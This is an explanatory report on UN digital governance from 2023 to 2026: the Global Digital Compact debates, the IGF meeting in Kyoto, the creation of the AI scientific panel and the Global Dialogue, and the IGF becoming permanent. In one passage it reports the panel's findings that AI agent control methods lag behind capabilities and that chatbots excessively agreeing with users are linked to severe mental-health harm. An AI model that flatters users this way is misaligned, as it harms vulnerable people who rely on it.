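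The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics that generally supports ICANN's model, made this point the next day. Its members went too far in the other direction when they claimed that paragraph 35 recognises only states, business and civil society. They quoted the first three entries but left out the two kinds of international body that follow. Gill's version doesn't quite match the text either, since paragraph 36 spreads the technical community across the groups rather than placing it in civil society. The academics could have relied more on the Tunis definition of internet governance, which names only governments, the private sector and civil society.

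The best evidence for the three executives is the ten-year review of WSIS in 2015, in which governments listed "the technical and academic communities" alongside civil society and the private sector. The technical community could therefore fairly say that Gill was departing from agreed language, although that language had been clear only since 2015, not since 2005.

The Internet Governance Project thought the label did not matter, because ICANN and the registries would keep their powers whatever the UN called them, and the main governments could not agree on a UN body to take those powers over. It thought the real dangers to a global internet came from national measures, such as bans on foreign apps and a British proposal against end-to-end encryption. This argument is convincing for ICANN, which does not depend on the UN, but less so for the IGF, which in 2023 needed the General Assembly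 to renew its mandate to continue. The label would also have affected who sat on the new forum's advisory group, where engineers might have had to compete with campaigners for places.

Mark Datysgeld, who sits on one of ICANN's policy councils, thought ICANN was right to react, and recalled its long rivalry with the ITU, in CircleID's *What ICANN’s Strong Stance on the UN’s Global Digital Compact Says About…*. He also pointed out that ICANN already contains groups for governments, business and civil society, so it makes little sense to classify it as just one of them. However, only two of the five regional address registries signed, and a contributor to the ICANN mailing list's *The Global Digital Compact* remarked that the set looked incomplete. The executives got what they wanted in the first draft of the Compact, which treated the technical community as a separate stakeholder and left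 out the Digital Cooperation Forum, according to ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024).

### The argument in Kyoto

Nobody in Kyoto knew that yet. On 8 October, at a session organised by the Indian group IT for Change and the Global Digital Justice Forum, Gill complained of "misinformation" that the UN was pulling digital policy to New York. He said the aim was to bring together the results of different meetings so that officials had a picture of the whole field. Governments might fill gaps such as AI, he said, by changing the mandates of existing forums or starting something new. "I'm not saying forums. I'm saying initiatives," he added, according to captions posted by the IGF. Guterres had gone further in the brief, plainly proposing a forum. Regine Grienberger, Germany's cyber ambassador, asked for the Compact to give the IGF "a strategic and fixed role".

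The main session on the Compact followed on 10 October. Digital Watch called the relationship between the IGF and the Digital Cooperation Forum the "elephant in the room". The Digital Cooperation Forum's name does not appear in the session captions, the IGF's *Global Digital Compact And Beyond* (2023), but speakers still argued about the relationship when they discussed what should come after the Compact.

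Participants' first concern was who would write the Compact. Valeria Bettancourt of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, said that hopes of the Compact strengthening the multistakeholder approach had faded. Organisations like hers got information late and did not know what the UN would do with their contributions. She suggested copying WSIS, where governments had been the main participants but others had taken part in the preparations and negotiations. Jordan Carter, who works for Australia's domain name administrator but was speaking for himself, also wanted stakeholders to take part directly and urged governments to move "from consulting us to involving us".

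Gill replied that his small team and the co-facilitators had collected contributions from more than 7,000 entities. He accepted that the UN had no perfect way to combine negotiation between governments with participation by others. He mentioned two partial models: the cybercrime treaty talks, which had included briefings between sessions, and talks on autonomous weapons, where negotiators had found ways to bring in experts. He also told participants to lobby their own governments and try to join their delegations. An online participant asked what would happen where governments did not want to work with critical voices, and no panellist answered directly.

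Both supporters and opponents of new institutions argued that small countries struggled to follow so many processes. Nigel Cassimire of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, which has 20 member states and territories, had asked what the UN was doing to reach small island countries, where many people had never heard of the Compact. Raúl Echeberría, speaking for the private sector, concluded from these countries' difficulties that governments should be very careful about creating new bureaucracies and should strengthen the IGF, whose agenda already matched the Compact's. In his closing remarks, Gill said that more than 160 countries "shouldn't be running from forum to forum" and then working out for themselves what a common view of digital policy looked like, because only a few countries and companies had the resources to do that. He said the UN therefore needed to make their task easier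 and fill the gaps, including the one on AI.

Gill was right about the burden, but his remedy depended on small delegations attending the hub and skipping some of the spokes. Guterres had not proposed closing any of the spokes, so a government that wanted to follow everything would have had one more meeting to attend. Echeberría's remedy adds no meeting but leaves the existing burden in place. Small island states can attend the IGF but often lack the money to participate properly, according to Digital Watch's account of another Kyoto session.

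Wilson, who co-wrote the August statement, spoke several times of rearranging deck chairs. He noted that young people, feminists and a homeless workers' movement had just put their questions to the panel in person, and thought this showed the strength of the IGF's model. He thought the IGF could follow up the Compact, perhaps with a wider remit, and saw no need to replicate the forum. Jeanette Hofmann, a professor of internet politics in Berlin, warned that internet governance, as well as the internet itself, could fragment. Bettancourt wanted the IGF's mandate extended and its discussions linked more strongly to the places where governments decide. She didn't think that would be enough, and called for taxes on large technology companies to pay for carrying out the Compact.

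The official summary posted by the IGF (2023) makes the session sound more united than it was. The rapporteur recorded that the IGF was the most suitable platform for monitoring the process and that there was "no need to create duplicative structures". Most speakers who addressed the point said they agreed, but Gill, who represented the man proposing the new structure, did not.

### What the IGF offered, and what it lacked

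The Leadership Panel wanted the IGF to follow up the Compact even before Guterres proposed a rival. In March 2023 members of one of its working groups agreed with a suggestion that the IGF become the Compact's "home" for implementation and monitoring, according to an IGF note (2023). In June the panel and the Multistakeholder Advisory Group offered to help draft the Compact, in a letter published by the IGF (2023). By July the panel had learned that it could not have a formal advisory role for the time being, and it settled for offering informal advice.

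The most detailed offer came in a letter of 16 October, four days after the Kyoto meeting closed. The IGF's leaders called it "best-suited" to review the Compact and proposed a dedicated track at each annual meeting. UN agencies and others would report on progress there, and the Secretary-General would join a debate on the state of digital cooperation. More than 100 national IGFs and 23 regional ones could hold their own discussions and report back. The IGF could do all this under its existing mandate. But the letter included no budget and no way to get governments to attend or respond to criticism.

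Those were known weaknesses. Vint Cerf, the panel's chair and a co-designer of the internet's basic protocols, had conceded in his *Opening statement at IGF Leadership Panel press conference* (2023) that the IGF should become "more output oriented". According to the July minutes, panel members discussed simpler messages, a special track for governments, ways to attract regulators and AI companies, and a funding strategy. They also planned an event in New York during the General Assembly, and Cerf, who worked for Google, offered to ask whether the company would pay for it.

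Researchers at IT for Change argued in Bot Populi that multistakeholder governance had helped large technology companies capture public policy, and that the IGF's open discussions did not lead to decisions. They did not want the Digital Cooperation Forum either, because they expected it to make the same faults worse. Guterres had cited the International Labour Organization as a model of three-party cooperation. The researchers replied that the organisation has rules on who nominates the representatives of workers and employers, and a body of labour rights to work from. Guterres had not explained who would choose the companies and civil society groups, or what rights and duties they would have.

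The Group of 77 also wanted digital governance to rest on WSIS, the Compact and the UN's 2030 development agenda together, Digital Watch reported. The IGF could not provide this alone. Its defenders also appealed to WSIS, but the Tunis compromise had paired the forum with "enhanced cooperation" among governments. A developing country could therefore support WSIS and still see the IGF as only half of what had been agreed. Guterres had not made clear whether the Digital Cooperation Forum was meant to provide the other half, and IT for Change asked whether it was.

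Earlier UN proposals had addressed some of these complaints. In 2019 the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation outlined an "IGF Plus". A "policy incubator" would look for gaps in regulation and send proposals to governments and other decision-makers, a "cooperation accelerator" would bring together institutions working on the same problem, and a help desk would offer advice. Governments and companies would contribute to a trust fund. In his 2020 Roadmap, Guterres added a high-level body, a more focused agenda, tracks for ministers and members of parliament, and a longer-term fundraising strategy. The Leadership Panel and a parliamentary track existed by the time of the Kyoto meeting. Datysgeld thought the Compact had probably absorbed the rest of the project.

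The incubator would have partly addressed the complaint that IGF discussions lead nowhere, because a body with authority would have received a written proposal, though that body could have ignored it. A ministerial track might have brought in more governments. Funding would have remained voluntary, and larger contributions from companies could have worsened the problem of corporate influence. IGF Plus also did not give the Group of 77 a process in which governments decide as equals.

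## What did governments decide about AI and about the IGF?

The UN ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia released the first full draft of the Global Digital Compact in April 2024. This thirteen-page "zero draft", summarised in CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, left out the Digital Cooperation Forum. Sweden and Rwanda had already omitted the forum from their September 2023 summary of the consultations, and it was still missing from the May 2024 revision.

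In place of the yearly forum Guterres had wanted, Sweden and Zambia proposed a High-Level Review of the Compact every two years, starting in the General Assembly's 2025–26 session. All stakeholders could take part, but governments would negotiate the closing declaration in advance. In May the ambassadors cut this to a single General Assembly meeting in the 2026–27 session. The review was later postponed by a year and is now due in September 2027, three years after governments adopted the Compact.

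### From the zero draft to the final text

In the zero draft, posted by Digital Watch, Sweden and Zambia proposed an international scientific panel on AI that would report every six months and warn early of risks when necessary. Experts from civil society, universities, companies, the technical community and government AI safety institutes would hold a yearly dialogue. Guterres would also set up a fund to pay for computing, data sets and training, with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions at its launch in 2025.

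The May revision, also posted by Digital Watch, turned the dialogue into a "Contact Group" of government officials responsible for AI. Everyone else would contribute from outside, for instance at the ITU's AI for Good summit. It also removed the panel's six-monthly deadline and its early warnings, but kept the fund. These changes would have made the UN's new AI forum less open than the Digital Cooperation Forum that many people had opposed. By September, governments had opened the dialogue to all stakeholders again and dropped the fund.

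Some civil society groups thought the ambassadors were moving too fast. Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) asked governments not to pre-empt the AI Advisory Body, which was still consulting, and called for a human rights impact assessment before the UN created any new institution. It also preferred yearly reports from the panel, and guidance that informed policy without prescribing it. Governments eventually adopted both features, but did not wait for the advisory body.

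The IGF's position improved between April and May. In the zero draft, Sweden and Zambia called it a "durable" platform for discussing internet policy and encouraged governments and companies to attend. In the May draft, they called it "the central forum" for multistakeholder discussion, proposed a commitment to support it financially, and invited it to hold a yearly discussion track on the Compact. The IGF's leaders had suggested such a track in October 2023 and had also wanted the IGF to lead the review of the Compact. Under the May draft, however, it would be only one of several contributors to the General Assembly's meeting.

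Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 in resolution 79/1. They recognised the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance. They also committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but left the details to resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted in August 2025.

The table compares these decisions with the AI Advisory Body's seven recommendations. A match does not prove that the advisory body influenced the decision, because Sweden and Zambia proposed a panel, a dialogue and a fund more than five months before the body published its final report.

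| Recommendation | Result | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Taken up | A panel of 40 experts that reports every year |
| Policy dialogue | Taken up, but weakened | One session a year instead of two, with only the 2026 and 2027 sessions mandated so far |
| AI standards exchange | Weakened | A call for standards organisations to work together |
| Capacity development network | Weakened | Support for partnerships and training, without a UN network |
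| Global fund for AI | Left out | A report on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity |
| Global AI data framework | Weakened | A working group on data governance in general |
| AI office | Broadened | An office for all digital technologies, built on the Tech Envoy's |

The fund fared worst. Governments asked for a report on voluntary financing options but promised no money, and even the target in the drafts was well below the yearly sums the advisory body had cited. Guterres delivered the report in July 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the report set out ways for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity".

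### The scientific panel

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and gave governments more control over its membership than they had over the advisory body, whose members Guterres chose himself. Guterres held an open call for the panel and proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed the members. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.

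This procedure also allowed governments to vote against the appointments. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The United States considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel therefore has stronger backing from governments than the advisory body had, but it lacks the support of the United States, which has more computing power than any other country.

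Panel members' main task is to assess existing research and present the results at each Global Dialogue. They may not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside their remit. They completed their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and presented it in Geneva in July 2026.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, summarises the panel's findings. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots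 agreeing excessively with their users and severe harm to mental health.

The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence, though the resolution also gave them little choice. Virginia Dignum, a former member of the AI Advisory Body, and four co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

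### The first Global Dialogue

The President of the General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers promised every country "a seat at the table" on the event's website, United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but not every country attended. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the session, counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. Even the lower count must include many of the countries that the advisory body had found missing from the smaller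 groups' AI initiatives.

Six months of consultations beforehand had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

Governments in Geneva showed the same division over human rights that an official from Gill's office had described in Kyoto. According to EJIL: Talk!, the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, whereas the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights in their joint statement. A government can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it, however, and Japan did not mention human rights either. The three scholars saw more hope of practical commitments on access to AI, which nearly everyone wanted.

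At the opening, Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons. He also proposed a child safety pledge for AI and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative warned against a race to the bottom and wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline.

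Governments adopted no agreement in Geneva. The main outcome was an 18-page summary that the co-chairs released under their own names on 8 September. They described four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI, not only access to it. The co-chairs conceded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which are most of what an agreement would have to settle.

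Independent judgements were mixed. Tanner and colleagues recorded a discussion among AI policy specialists two weeks later. Several were fairly optimistic, and more than one thought that governments of the Global South had had their first real opportunity to shape global AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and worried about what would come next, because the UN's leadership was changing and the General Assembly had mandated only one more session. One speaker thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions rather than write new rules.

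Joris de Mooij, an analyst at New York University, argued in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that including every country makes the Dialogue legitimate but makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also hold negotiations between governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance, as de Mooij explains in the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The results will inform the Compact review that September.

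### How the Dialogue differs from the IGF

IGF participants propose the sessions. For the Geneva meeting, the organisers consulted widely on the themes, but governments had already set the subjects in resolution 79/325, and the President of the General Assembly had chosen the two ambassadors in charge.

Speaking was also more formal in Geneva than in Kyoto. The United Nations asked governments to nominate heads of state, ministers or other high-level representatives, and other organisations to nominate senior representatives. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours in the opening high-level debate, followed by one hour for everyone else. Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum, in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, called the event a closed meeting whose delegates the organisers had reviewed beforehand. The young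 people and housing activists who questioned the panel in Kyoto would have found it harder to do so in Geneva.

Neither meeting can bind anyone, but only governments will negotiate the common understandings in 2027, and the IGF has no similar negotiation. A company or campaign group that wants to influence the wording will have to persuade a delegation, much as Gill advised people to do in Kyoto.

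### What became of Gill's office

Amandeep Singh Gill stayed at the UN, and his office became more secure. In the May 2024 draft of the Compact, Sweden and Zambia asked for a permanent office in the UN Secretariat that would absorb the Tech Envoy's staff and resources. The resulting Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies also supports follow-up to the Compact. Gill attended the Geneva Dialogue as Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to Xinhua.

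Gill's office shares the job of coordination with the United Nations Group on the Information Society, an older network of UN agencies with a secretariat at the ITU. In the December 2025 review, governments called for a stronger role for the group and described it as the UN system's mechanism for coherent policy and programmes on "digital matters". They only noted the creation of Gill's office and asked it to work closely with existing mechanisms. The agencies that had long run the WSIS work therefore kept much of their influence.

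### The IGF becomes permanent

The General Assembly concluded the WSIS+20 review on 17 December 2025 with resolution 80/173. Governments decided in paragraph 99 that the IGF "shall be made a permanent forum of the United Nations". Its mandate no longer needs to be renewed for five or ten years at a time. The next WSIS review, in 2035, is to assess progress.

The UN General Assembly also tried to give the forum's discussions more effect. It asked the IGF to report its results to the relevant UN bodies and called on those bodies to take them into account. The IGF must also report each year to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development on how it is improving its methods and broadening participation. Governments and agencies do not have to act on what participants say, but the IGF now has a regular way to pass on their conclusions, which it lacked in 2023.

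The resolution partly accommodates governments that had wanted a larger role. The IGF is to work on a dialogue among governments, "with the participation of all stakeholders". Governments also reaffirmed the promise of "enhanced cooperation" from the Tunis compromise, but they only recalled an earlier group's work on it and created no new process. On finance for developing countries, they asked UN agencies to form an internal task force within existing resources and report on gaps in 2027, but did not set up a fund. Developing countries kept their main principles in the text but gained few new processes and little new money.

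Governments said little new about AI. They noted the Compact's approach and the work on the scientific panel, and welcomed the Global Dialogue. Their most specific request was for a UN working group to map existing AI training, fill the gaps with measures such as a fellowship for officials, and report to the Geneva session. They gave the IGF no separate role in AI governance, although it may discuss emerging issues and is supposed to involve more developing countries in debates on emerging technologies. Guterres's 2023 brief placed the internet at the IGF and AI elsewhere, and that division has largely survived.

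In the review, governments also had to decide how WSIS and the Compact would work together. They kept both and asked the Group on the Information Society for a joint plan, due in 2026, to avoid duplicated work. The agencies responsible for the WSIS goals must link those goals to the Compact's commitments, and the IGF will contribute to the 2027 review of the Compact. This is close to the combination the Group of 77 had asked for in 2023.

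### Money, and the meeting in Nairobi

Governments made the IGF permanent without committing to pay for it from the UN's regular budget. They said the secretariat should stay in UN DESA on a "stable and sustainable basis" with appropriate staff and resources, subject to the UN's usual budget procedures. They invited the Secretary-General to propose a way of funding it during the session that ended in September 2026. In comments on a late draft, the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a Paris-based organisation, had suggested specifying a mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions, but governments left that out.

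The request came at a bad time, because any regular budget money for the IGF would have to compete with programmes that are already losing staff. In October 2025 Guterres proposed a regular budget for 2026 that was 15.1 per cent smaller than the one approved for 2025, and warned of a "race to bankruptcy" if countries did not pay their dues, according to Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025).

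In April 2026 UN DESA convened experts in New York to discuss how to carry out the permanent mandate, according to the Internet Governance Forum (2026). In July the Forum's *IGF Trust Fund* page still described the secretariat as dependent on voluntary contributions. The clearest improvement in funding is a one-off gift of $1 million from ICANN, reported in CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum*. That is more than a third of what Finland, the largest donor, had given since 2006, according to the Forum's figures. The gift will help with running costs, but it also makes the IGF more reliant on ICANN, whose powers are regularly debated at the Forum.

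The next IGF is due to take place in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. Its theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", and the organisers expect more than 9,000 participants, according to the *IGF 2026* page. The *IGF 2026 schedule*, published on 5 December 2026, lists 359 sessions, almost the same number as in Kyoto.
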